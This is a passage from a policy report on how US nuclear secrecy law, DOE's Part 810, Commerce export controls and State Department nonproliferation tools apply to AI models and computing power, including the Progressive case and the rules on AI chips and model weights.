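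The risk of political interference is harder to remove. Officials with the power to approve models could use it to reward friendly companies and punish critics, and a judge has already found that the administration retaliated against Anthropic. In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu recommends using federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. These centers do not depend on the developers' money, but officials would still make the final decision. NNSA's three weapons laboratories are centers of the same legal type, so the proposal would suit tests of models' nuclear risks, though the laboratories are also customers of the companies they would assess.

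The evidence behind a nuclear finding against a model would be classified, so the company might have to accept a ban without seeing most of the reasons for it. Courts have procedures for classified evidence, and some developers employ people with clearances, but a small company may have nobody who is allowed to read it.

A review limited to nuclear risk would cost less than a general licence and be harder to abuse. The government already has the experts, and politics could influence a finding that a model gives real help with a bomb less easily than a finding that it is broadly unsafe. The benefit would also be modest. Nuclear security experts regard obtaining nuclear material as the main obstacle to a bomb, so few findings would justify a ban, and a foreign developer might later publish a comparable model. In that case, the ban would have given the agencies that protect nuclear material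 some time to prepare.

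## Does nuclear secrecy law apply to what a model says?

No court appears to have decided whether nuclear secrecy law applies to a model's output, and DOE has not published a position. The question matters because the Atomic Energy Act comes closer than any other statute to letting the government stop a model over nuclear risk. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" violate the Act. If a model's answers can contain Restricted Data, that power may extend to the company that runs the model.

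### What counts as Restricted Data

The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Restricted Data* lists the three subjects the Act covers: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified. It also excludes most advice about dirty bombs, because the strong radioactive sources used in medicine and industry are generally not special nuclear material.

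Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the start and stays so until the government releases it. Congress set up this arrangement in 1946 and kept it in the 1954 Act. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the definition doesn't depend on who produced the data or whether the government ever held it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that, on this reading, even an undergraduate who works out a weapons secret alone has created Restricted Data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the Restricted Data system as a precedent for restricting AI research.

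DOE's Office of Classification uses a rule known as Part 1045, found in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, to decide what stays secret. The rule is narrower than the Act's definition. The office's director may classify new information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt. The director considers whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help another country or terrorists get a weapon, and how much the public would gain from it. Basic science and most civil reactor technology are generally unclassified under the rule, so most questions students ask a chatbot don't involve secret information.

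Only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and DOE must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. This rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that information is born secret. A developer could argue that its model's answers are not Restricted Data until one of those officials classifies them. The government could reply that the statute overrides the rule and makes no exception for private work.

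The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) would make the rule, Part 1045, expire in July 2031 unless the Secretary extends it. DOE planned for this change to take effect on 13 July 2026 if nobody raised significant objections. If the rule expired, the Act's definition and penalties would remain in force, but the written-decision requirement that protects private authors might not.

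### What the Act punishes

The Act has separate offences for giving out Restricted Data and for obtaining it. The table combines those in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data*.

| Offence | Who can commit it | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
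| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | Ten years in prison or a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Current and former federal employees, soldiers, contractors and licensees | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

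Only the Attorney General can bring a case, according to PolicyRisk's *General Provisions*, a summary of the statute. The first three offences also cover attempts and conspiracies, and prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for them.

A model is not a legal person, so any case would have to be against a user or a company. A case against the user would be easier, because somebody who asks a chatbot for weapons secrets in order to attack the United States is probably attempting to acquire Restricted Data, even if the model refuses to answer.

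Developers don't usually want to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would probably rely on the "reason to believe" offence. Knowing that a few of its millions of users may be malicious gives a company little reason to believe that someone will use a particular answer to do harm. Zhang and Henderson think a court might require less than that, and that a company's own warnings about nuclear and other weapons risks could count against it. If they are right, the law would discourage developers from testing their models and publishing their concerns, because doing so would put them at greater legal risk than not testing at all.

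The contractor offence may be a bigger problem for developers than its small fine suggests. It requires no intent to harm anyone, and its wording covers contractors of any federal agency. Several leading AI companies are or have been federal contractors. Congress was presumably thinking of people who learn secrets through government work, and a court might limit the offence to them. But if NNSA warned a contractor that its model was giving out Restricted Data and the company kept selling access, the government could argue that the company was breaking the law. The Attorney General could then seek an injunction, which is available for a breach of any part of the Act.

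### The magazine that the government stopped

In 1979 the government used that injunction power against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and DOE employees about the hydrogen bomb and worked out the main idea behind it without seeing classified documents. DOE obtained his article before publication, and the government sued. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government argued that although the underlying science was public, the article set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

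Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one faster. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because its documents were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction.

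The magazine appealed. In September, days after the appeals court heard the case, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, which contained much of the same information. The government dropped its suit the next day, the court dismissed the appeal without ruling on the merits, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

The case shows that one trial judge was willing to stop publication for about six months. No higher court decided whether he was right, and Morland was never convicted. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the decision does not bind other courts, but they see a "high chance" of liability if a model pieces together nuclear information from public sources. That estimate is too confident, particularly about criminal liability, which the case never tested.

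### How a chatbot differs from a magazine

The parallel with Morland is still close. A model trained on the open literature may connect facts that nobody has published together, and the government's argument in 1979 was about that kind of connection. DOE's rule also provides for "classification by association or compilation", under which items that are harmless on their own become secret when combined.

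But Morland deliberately wrote a single article, and DOE could mark the passages it objected to. A developer may not know that its model can make a particular connection. The model also generates a new answer each time, and may be right in one conversation and wrong in the next. A court would have to forbid a type of answer rather than a specific text, and the developer could not comply without learning what the forbidden answer looks like, which is itself secret. The developer would then need a filter. Even the filter that Anthropic built with NNSA missed some harmful prompts, so a judge would have to decide how many misses to allow.

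A chatbot also differs from a magazine in that it may reveal a secret to a single user without anyone else noticing. Such a leak is less widespread than publication but harder to detect. If the user supplied most of the facts and the model only connected them, it is also unclear who "communicated" the secret.

What counts as Restricted Data may also depend on how a developer releases its model. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a company can block dangerous answers on its own servers, only the answers might be Restricted Data. If anyone can retrieve a secret from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be. The Act's list of things that can contain Restricted Data includes a "model", though Congress meant physical ones. An injunction issued after the weights were released would be as useless as the order against *The Progressive* was once Hansen's letter had appeared.

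### Does an answer to a foreign user need permission?

The Atomic Energy Act can restrict information that is not secret. Section 57b requires anyone under US jurisdiction to get the Energy Secretary's authorisation before taking part, even indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad. DOE applies this requirement through Part 810, a rule that NNSA administers. Part 810 covers assistance with reactors, fuel, enrichment and reprocessing, but not weapon design. Assistance includes training, consulting and passing on working knowledge, as well as providing documents. Commerce has separate licensing rules for many related goods and for software.

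The permission required depends on the technology and its destination. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026), companies can send certain nuclear technology and assistance to 51 destinations without advance approval, but must report it. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026) explains that these destinations have a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and raise no other policy or security concerns. Exports to other destinations, including China and Russia, need specific authorisation, as does help with enrichment or reprocessing anywhere. Authorisations can also cover a country's nationals, so talking to a foreign engineer inside the United States may count as an export.

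A developer would probably rely on the exemption for publicly available information, which should cover a model that repeats a textbook. It is less clear whether it covers a model that spends a week helping a foreign engineer find out why a plant isn't working, because the diagnosis may be new even if the individual facts are public. Such help looks more like consulting than publishing. The developer could reply that the information is public because the model would give the same help to anyone who asked, but that argument would also exempt any consultant who accepted all customers.

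There is reason to doubt that DOE reads Part 810 so broadly. If ordinary answers about reactors counted as assistance, developers would have to report huge numbers of conversations with users in the 51 permitted destinations and seek approval for many others, and DOE does not appear to have asked them to. Part 810 lets a company ask DOE whether a planned activity is covered, so a developer could get an answer without going to court. If any developer has asked, neither it nor DOE has made the exchange public.

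Part 810 may still matter more than the secrecy rules because it covers the plants that make weapons-usable material, and getting that material is the main obstacle to building a bomb.

### The free-speech problem

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to stop speech in advance (a "prior restraint"). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, studied two related proposals, licensing AI models and classifying AI research. They think a model has no speech rights of its own, but the Amendment probably protects text people produce with it. The Amendment probably does not protect model weights. In the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s, over a licence to publish encryption software, the appeals court's reasoning favoured code that people read over code that only instructs a machine, and weights are more like the latter. The case set no binding precedent.

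Mark and Scher consider secrecy rules for research harder to defend than a licensing scheme. Courts presume that a classic prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They discuss AI research, but the same test would probably apply if the government tried to suppress a user's nuclear conversation. The government might fail that test if the model had only given a good answer about one step of a bomb project, because the plotter would still need material, equipment and time. It would have a better chance against a model that gave reliable, detailed weapon designs to anyone who asked.

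### Is the Act worth using?

Supporters of using the Act can point out that it already exists, applies to private companies and can be applied before a model is released. Zhang and Henderson add that DOE or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's answers. That would be a large change, since NNSA has so far needed the consent of any company that keeps its weights private. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure, particularly for smaller developers that have no contacts in Washington. They also warn that the Act may override state laws on nuclear information, so relying on it could weaken the states' efforts.

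The White House assumed in 2024 that the Act applied to AI in some way. NSM-25 required DOE to include in its yearly assessment any corrective action needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. The White House did not explain whether it meant secrets that a model generates independently or only those that testers and developers handle during an evaluation. DOE has not published its recommendations.

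If the government sues over an answer, people can infer that the answer is probably right, or at least close. The suit against *The Progressive* made Morland's theory more credible than a freelance writer could have made it, and encouraged others to look for the same information. A suit against an AI company could send curious users to the model before a judge had ruled. Closed hearings would help, but in 1979 they kept the magazine's lawyers from sharing the secret filings with their own clients.

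Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct secrets. The Act is most useful against a user who is plainly seeking a weapon, because the intent is clear and nobody has to confirm the model's answer in public. For a developer, the Act probably matters more as a reason to take a private warning from NNSA seriously than as the basis for a case the government would want to bring.

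## What do Commerce's nonproliferation controls cover?

Many goods that a nuclear weapons programme would buy also have ordinary industrial uses. A US company may need a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, to sell these dual-use goods abroad. BIS's nuclear controls are decades old and mostly concern physical goods. In May 2025, BIS explained how some of them also apply to chips and computing power used to train an AI model for a weapons programme.

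### Who licenses what

BIS's Office of Nonproliferation and Foreign Policy Controls, which older documents call the Office of Nonproliferation and Treaty Compliance, is responsible for nuclear goods. One of its four divisions, the Nuclear and Missile Technology Controls Division, sets policy and handles licences for the dual-use goods that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed to control. The division also covers missile technology and reviews licences for commercial firearms and ammunition.

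The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses exports of reactors and nuclear material, and DOE authorises technical help for foreign nuclear plants under Part 810. The NRC's export rule, in eCFR, leaves some related equipment to Commerce, including reactor control systems and simulators. A company selling a reactor abroad might therefore need an NRC licence for the reactor, DOE authorisation for its engineers' advice and a BIS licence for the operators' training simulator. BIS's nuclear division also takes part in NRC and DOE reviews, so the three agencies are less likely to disagree about the same customer.

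### Goods on the control list

An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives the reasons for controlling each item. A 1978 law requires BIS to identify goods that could be significant for nuclear explosives if a buyer used them without authorisation. BIS's *Nuclear nonproliferation* explains that these goods are labelled NP and together form the Nuclear Referral List.

Commerce divides its nonproliferation (NP) controls into two columns. Goods in NP column 1 need a licence for every destination except certain members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Most are goods that all the group's members have agreed to control. Goods in NP column 2 need a licence only for China, Macau and a group of countries that raise nuclear concerns. The United States controls column 2 goods unilaterally, so a buyer it turns away may be able to get them legally from another country.

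Officials who review an application ask whether the goods suit the stated purpose and whether that purpose makes sense for the buyer. They consider how much the item matters for nuclear work, whether it would go to an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and whether anyone in the deal has bought goods illegally or diverted earlier shipments. They also look at the destination country's treaty commitments, its export controls, and intelligence about its nuclear intentions. Exports to China face extended review or denial if they would directly and significantly help its nuclear weapons. BIS generally refuses applications for Russia and Belarus, with exceptions such as support for Russian-built nuclear power plants.

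### Unlisted goods and services

No list can include every pump, computer or power supply that a weapons programme might use. BIS therefore has a catch-all rule, section 744.2, which eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* sets out. An exporter needs a licence for any item under BIS's authority, listed or not, if it knows that the item will contribute to any of these activities:

- work on a nuclear explosive device or its parts
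- work on reactors and certain other nuclear facilities that international inspectors do not cover
- work on plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel, or make heavy water or plutonium fuel, even if inspectors do cover them

The rule exempts exports to a list of countries that are mostly US allies. It does not mention radiological weapons.

Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, "knowing" includes having reason to know, so an exporter can break the rule by ignoring obvious warning signs. BIS can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence, using the same kind of "is informed" notice that Commerce sent Anthropic about Fable 5. An official may give the notice by telephone but must confirm it in writing within two working days. A company must obey the rule even if it has received no notice.

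Section 744.2 covers goods, software and technology, while Section 744.6 covers what Americans and US companies do for foreign weapons programmes, even when they export nothing. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, they need a licence to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist a nuclear explosive programme in any country not on the same list of exempt countries. BIS allows no exceptions and must refuse a licence if the help would make a material contribution to the programme. The rule does not apply to activities already covered by another agency's licensing rules or prohibitions, such as Part 810 or Treasury sanctions.

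Section 744.6 matters particularly for AI because companies usually sell computing power and model access as services. As worded, it would also apply to a developer that knew a customer was using its chatbot for a foreign bomb programme. The developer could learn this from a flag raised by a nuclear filter like the one on Claude.

### How the agencies review an application

When a US manufacturer applies to sell a listed machine to a company abroad, BIS checks the application and normally sends it to the Departments of Energy, State and Defense, unless they have agreed to let BIS decide that type of case alone. BIS's *Part 750*, the rule on processing applications, also still names the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the government closed in 1999. The rule gives no role to CAISI, Commerce's model-testing body.

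Agencies can discuss a nuclear-related licence application in the Subgroup on Nuclear Export Coordination, which the State Department chairs. The subgroup reviews goods on the Nuclear Referral List and unlisted goods going to a country or buyer of nuclear concern. An agency that wants to refuse the licence must give its reasons and cite the law behind them. If an agency has not replied after 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection, so a short-staffed agency can lose its chance to object by missing the deadline.

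When the agencies disagree, the dispute moves up through three bodies and can end with the President.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 |
| Recommendations | Energy, State and Defense | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair decides | 14, plus 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Members vote | 11, plus 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Members vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 11, plus 5 to appeal |
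| Final appeal | President | No limit in the rule |

The limits add up to 90 days, the time by which the agencies must settle an application or send it to the President. The wait can be longer because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while US officials check the buyer in person, and while a foreign government prepares assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* also describes the committee's 14 days as an average.

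NNSA does much of the Energy Department's licence review. According to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), its nonproliferation office and the national laboratories review dual-use licences for any contribution to weapons of mass destruction, and they are now expanding into microelectronics. A separate NNSA office tests AI models. Its findings could help the licence reviewers, for example by showing which technologies models have made easier to use, but NNSA does not appear to have said whether the reviewers receive them.

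### Computing power for a weapons model

On 13 May 2025 BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on how the catch-all rules apply to AI. It had concluded that access to advanced chips for training models could help with weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A company may therefore need a licence if it knows that a model will serve either purpose and it does any of the following:

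- exports advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the recipient will use them to train the model for a party based in one of those countries
- transfers chips that are already abroad to that use
- provides a service, as a US person, that may help to train the model for such a party

BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding facts that would trigger the licence requirement. It also threatened foreign companies that train such models with placement on the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US goods. BIS can list a company that has broken no US rule.

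The statement is guidance on existing rules and created no new offence. It covers only model training for parties based in the embargoed countries and Macau, but sections 744.2 and 744.6 are not limited to those places. A supplier that knowingly helps a nuclear weapons programme elsewhere could still need a licence, unless the country is on the exempt list. The statement does not cover customers who use a finished model, though section 744.6 may apply to a company that knowingly serves them.

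All of this depends on the supplier knowing what the model is for, and a weapons programme has every reason to hide that.

### The model-weights rule and what replaced it

The Biden administration had tried a control that applied regardless of the customer's purpose. In January 2025 it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, the weights of the most capable models. The new list entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS used the number of calculations as a rough measure of a model's ability.

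The rule would have limited where a developer could send a general model that happened to be good at nuclear work. It would have done less to control specialised models, because a weapons programme could probably train one for a narrow scientific task with far fewer than 10^26 calculations.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because two days before most of its requirements were due to begin in May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce them and planned to rescind the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement itself counted as a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS had sent a final rule to the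 White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March.

BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the interim rule removed the control on model weights. The new rule restricts computing power instead, so no entry on the control list now covers weights as such. A US developer that sends closed weights abroad could still need a licence under the catch-all rules or if BIS sends it a notice.

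The replacement, section 744.24, applies to chips in data centers that serve customers based in China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center provides, or will provide, such a customer with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. The control also applies after the chips are delivered, so a foreign data center that later starts selling that much computing power to such a customer needs BIS's permission. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips and says that data centers already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

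This is much less computing than the old rule on weights was meant to cover. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 calculations.

The new test is easier to apply than the May 2025 statement because a supplier can check a customer's ownership more easily than its intentions. But the test leaves out customers based in other countries and those that rent less computing power. For them, whether the controls apply still depends on what the supplier knows.

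The rule may face the same legal objection as the Fable 5 letter, that remote use is not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act but issued the rule without waiting for the bill to become law. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

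### A cloud customer with a weapons programme

A US cloud company might rent computing power in Virginia to an engineering firm from a country that is not on the exempt list. While answering a technical question, one of the cloud company's employees might learn that the firm is training a model for its government's nuclear weapons programme.

The chips have not left the United States, so section 744.2 may not apply, and the new rule on data centers probably doesn't either. But the cloud company is a US person, the rental is a service, and the company now knows that the service may assist a nuclear explosive programme. Under section 744.6 it must stop unless it has a licence, which BIS would have to refuse if the computing made a material contribution. In practice, the company has to end the contract. If the customer is in a country under broad US sanctions, Treasury rules may already have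 forbidden the rental. If the servers were abroad, continuing the rental could also count as an unlicensed transfer of the chips to a new use.

Neither section 744.2 nor section 744.6 requires the company to tell BIS about the customer. It would have good reason to, if only to show that it stopped promptly. BIS could then warn other US cloud companies by individual notice and add the customer to the Entity List. If the company just closes the account, BIS receives no licence application, and the customer can try another provider that doesn't know about the weapons programme.

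BIS can't watch what customers run on rented computers, so it depends on license applications, tips, intelligence and its own investigations. The cloud company often knows little more, because it sees who pays and how much computing they use, but the customer's data may be encrypted. A training run for weapons work could look much like one for civil engineering. BIS's inspectors can visit a data center abroad and confirm that the servers are there, but a visit wouldn't show what the servers had been used for.

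### When a model has taught the buyer what to order

The older controls have an advantage here because a machine on the Nuclear Referral List needs the same licence whether the buyer learned about it from a professor, a textbook or a chatbot. The supplier applies for the licence, and officials judge the goods, the buyer and the destination. A novice who knows exactly what to buy still has to explain why a company with no history in the field needs that machine.

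AI could help such a buyer write a more convincing application, which would weaken the parts of the review that rely on paperwork. But reviewers can also use intelligence, records of past refusals and visits to the buyer's premises. Export controls have two large gaps that existed before AI. They do not apply to ordinary sales inside the United States, which leaves other laws and suppliers' own caution to prevent dangerous sales there, and a foreign supplier selling foreign goods usually needs permission only from its own government.

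In July 2025 BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, for exporting software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes those organisations as critical to China's nuclear weapons modernisation. The penalty may deter other companies, but it came after the products had reached the buyers.

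### Delays, penalties and staff

BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025. They took an average of 62 days, only two more than in 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown near the end of the year. These figures cover all controlled goods, so a difficult nuclear case may have taken much longer.

Civil and criminal penalties rose far more, from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. BIS calls this an 18-fold increase, though its own totals show about a 20-fold increase. Cadence accounted for almost nine-tenths of the $108 million in civil penalties. Indictments rose from 112 to 162.

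Few of these cases seem to concern nuclear goods. BIS counts 65 convictions in the fiscal year ending September 2025, including some for drug trafficking, gun smuggling and exporting stolen cars. The biggest cases of early 2026 concerned chips. In February, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for selling chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. In March, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China.

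In fiscal 2025 BIS also made 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. The other 1,786 took place after the goods had arrived, when an inspector can discover a diversion but may not be able to reverse it.

BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no number. According to the law firm Torres Trade Law, BIS also wants money to hire engineers and other technical experts who can assess complex technologies. But its other work has grown too. In its 2026 budget request, BIS (2025) said it was conducting "far more than ever" of the investigations that can lead to tariffs on imports such as steel and cars, and its head has since asked for another $20 million for the unit that runs them.

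## What does the State Department's nonproliferation bureau do?

A foreign company selling foreign goods usually needs no American licence, so the US government has to persuade other governments to stop dangerous sales. For twenty years, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) was mainly responsible for this, and it also helped review US export licences. In July 2025 the department merged ISN into a new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN).

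### How ISN became ACN

Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, created the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) in 2005 by merging two older bureaus, one for arms control and one for nonproliferation. She expected the change to help keep unconventional weapons from terrorists, Boese reports in *State Department Announces Reorganization*. An archived State Department page, *Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN)*, describes the bureau's mission as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and advanced conventional weapons, and reversing it where it had already happened. ISN later worked on semiconductors too. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was developing a secure platform for suppliers to share export licensing data.

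In 2010, the Obama administration moved several ISN offices into a separate arms control bureau, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio partly undid that split in 2025 by merging the two bureaus.

DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who oversees ACN, testified in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the two bureaus were often at odds before the merger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, agreed that the division was hard to explain, since both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs, but thought money and staff would matter much more than the structure. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* criticised the plan as a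 further cut in the government's capacity to deal with these weapons. FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, noted that the merged bureau would have fewer leadership positions.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the merger weakened the department's nonproliferation work. The department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in the month of the reorganisation, but DiNanno gave no staff numbers for ACN and did not list its offices. His budget figure of $9.1 billion covers all five bureaus he oversees, including those for counterterrorism, drug enforcement and military aid. He described ACN's work without mentioning the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Proliferation Security Initiative, but he credited the bureau with export controls and interdiction, so ISN's main tasks have probably continued.

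The reorganisation also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which leads the department's work on AI threats to national security. DiNanno said this work included "imposing costs on adversaries who engage in malicious behavior with AI systems". If a foreign model gave real help with a bomb, ACN would have the nuclear expertise and Emerging Threats would lead on AI. Both bureaus report to DiNanno, so he could settle who does what, but he did not mention such a case in his testimony.

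### Agreeing on what to control

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of 48 governments that agree on which nuclear exports to control. It formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using a reactor and material that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes. State leads the American side of the negotiations. The group keeps one list of items made specially for nuclear use and another of dual-use items. The lists have no legal force, so each government writes them into national law. Most of the goods on BIS's Nuclear Referral List, for example, come from the group's lists. Several governments outside the group also follow them.

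A shared list makes it harder for a buyer refused by one country to get the same machine from another. Members also tell each other when they refuse a dual-use sale, so that another supplier does not unknowingly approve it.

The lists cover software and technology as well as goods. "Technology" means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and can include training and consulting as well as documents. The lists exempt basic science and information in the public domain.

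These definitions could cover some of what a model produces, but governments wrote them for transfers between people and firms. When an engineer emails a drawing to a foreign buyer, officials can identify the sender, the document and the recipient. A chatbot may compose its answer from public sources, and the developer may never learn what it wrote. A government could still decide that a detailed answer about a listed machine is controlled technology, but like DOE under Part 810, it would be unsure whether the exemption for public information applies.

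The group could instead add certain models to its lists, but it would need a test that licensing officers in 48 countries could apply. Officers can measure how precisely a machine tool cuts, but to measure how much a model would help a bomb-maker, they would need tests of its nuclear knowledge that governments keep secret. The amount of computing used in training is easier to check, and the Biden administration used it in its abandoned rule on model weights, but a computing threshold would also cover many models that are no help with nuclear work.

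Every member, including Russia and China, must consent to any new entry. The members negotiate in private, so a proposal on AI models could circulate for years without outsiders hearing of it.

### Punishing suppliers

State and the Treasury can impose sanctions on foreign companies and people who help weapons programmes. Their broadest power comes from Executive Order 13382, which George W. Bush signed in 2005. It lets them freeze the American assets of anyone who gives "financial, material, technological or other support" to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and it bars Americans from doing business with them. A separate law, the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act, targets foreigners who trade in sensitive goods, services or technology with those three countries.

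Sanctions are the easiest of State's older tools to apply to AI assistance. The 2005 order covers services and doesn't require the help to appear on any control list, so sanctions could apply to a foreign developer that tailored a model for a nuclear weapons programme, or to a foreign cloud company that knowingly trained one. Most such companies would take the threat seriously, because sanctions could cut them off from American customers, chips and banks.

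Sanctions would be much harder to use against a developer that published an open-weight model and did not know who downloaded it. The order's wording is broad, but the emergency powers law behind it limits the President's power to restrict "informational materials", and the developer could argue that published weights qualify.

### Stopping a shipment

The Proliferation Security Initiative covers goods already in transit. President George W. Bush launched it in 2003, and more than 100 governments have endorsed it, though China never has. Participating governments promise to use their own laws to stop and search ships, aircraft and vehicles that they suspect of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related goods. The initiative has no headquarters or treaty, but the United States has separate boarding agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia, whose flags many merchant ships fly.

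The best-known seizure of this kind was in October 2003, when the United States and its partners diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and found uranium enrichment parts bound for Libya. American officials credited the initiative, while others involved said the operation had begun separately. Either way, the seizure shows that governments can work together to stop a shipment that none of them controls alone.

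ACN also sends other governments demarches, formal diplomatic messages asking them to act. DiNanno said it had sent more than 100 to stop shipments that would help produce missiles. He gave no figure for nuclear goods and did not say how many of the requests succeeded.

Interdiction can stop equipment or material that a plotter orders on an AI model's advice, but it can't stop the advice itself, because a chatbot's answer involves no cargo to search.

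### Helping other governments enforce their laws

A small country may have an export control list but nobody who can recognise a listed machine, so a supplier there could ship one without officials noticing the violation. ISN tackled this through its Export Control and Related Border Security programme, which helped partner governments write export laws and trained their licensing officers, customs inspectors and prosecutors.

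The same programme could train officials to recognise risky sales of computing power or AI services. The training would help only where national law covers services, and many countries' export laws focus on goods.

State also works with other governments on nuclear smuggling and terrorism. It has agreed with individual countries on how to investigate seizures, prosecute smugglers and trace the material to its source. In 2006 the United States and Russia founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, in which almost 90 governments shared methods and rehearsed their response to an attack. Its official meetings stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Though unrelated to AI, the end of these meetings may matter more than a gap in the rules on AI models, because smugglers cross borders and much of the world's weapons-usable material is in Russia.

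ACN also helps vet visa applicants who might gain unauthorised access to sensitive technology. DiNanno said that visa denials on these grounds more than doubled in 2025, mainly for Chinese nationals. Vetting people who could gain hands-on experience in American laboratories remains useful if that is still the part of weapons work that is hardest to learn from AI models. A country must sign an agreement committing it to inspections and other safeguards before it can buy American reactors, and ACN negotiates these agreements. One had entered into force since the merger, and the bureau had finished negotiating with five more partners.

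### AI and the nonproliferation treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers some AI assistance, although governments negotiated it in the 1960s. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek or receive "any assistance" in making them. If one of these governments used a chatbot to design a bomb, it would therefore break the treaty, just as it would with help from a foreign scientist. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help these countries make nuclear weapons "in any way", but it is less clear whether one of them breaks that promise by letting a private company publish a capable model.

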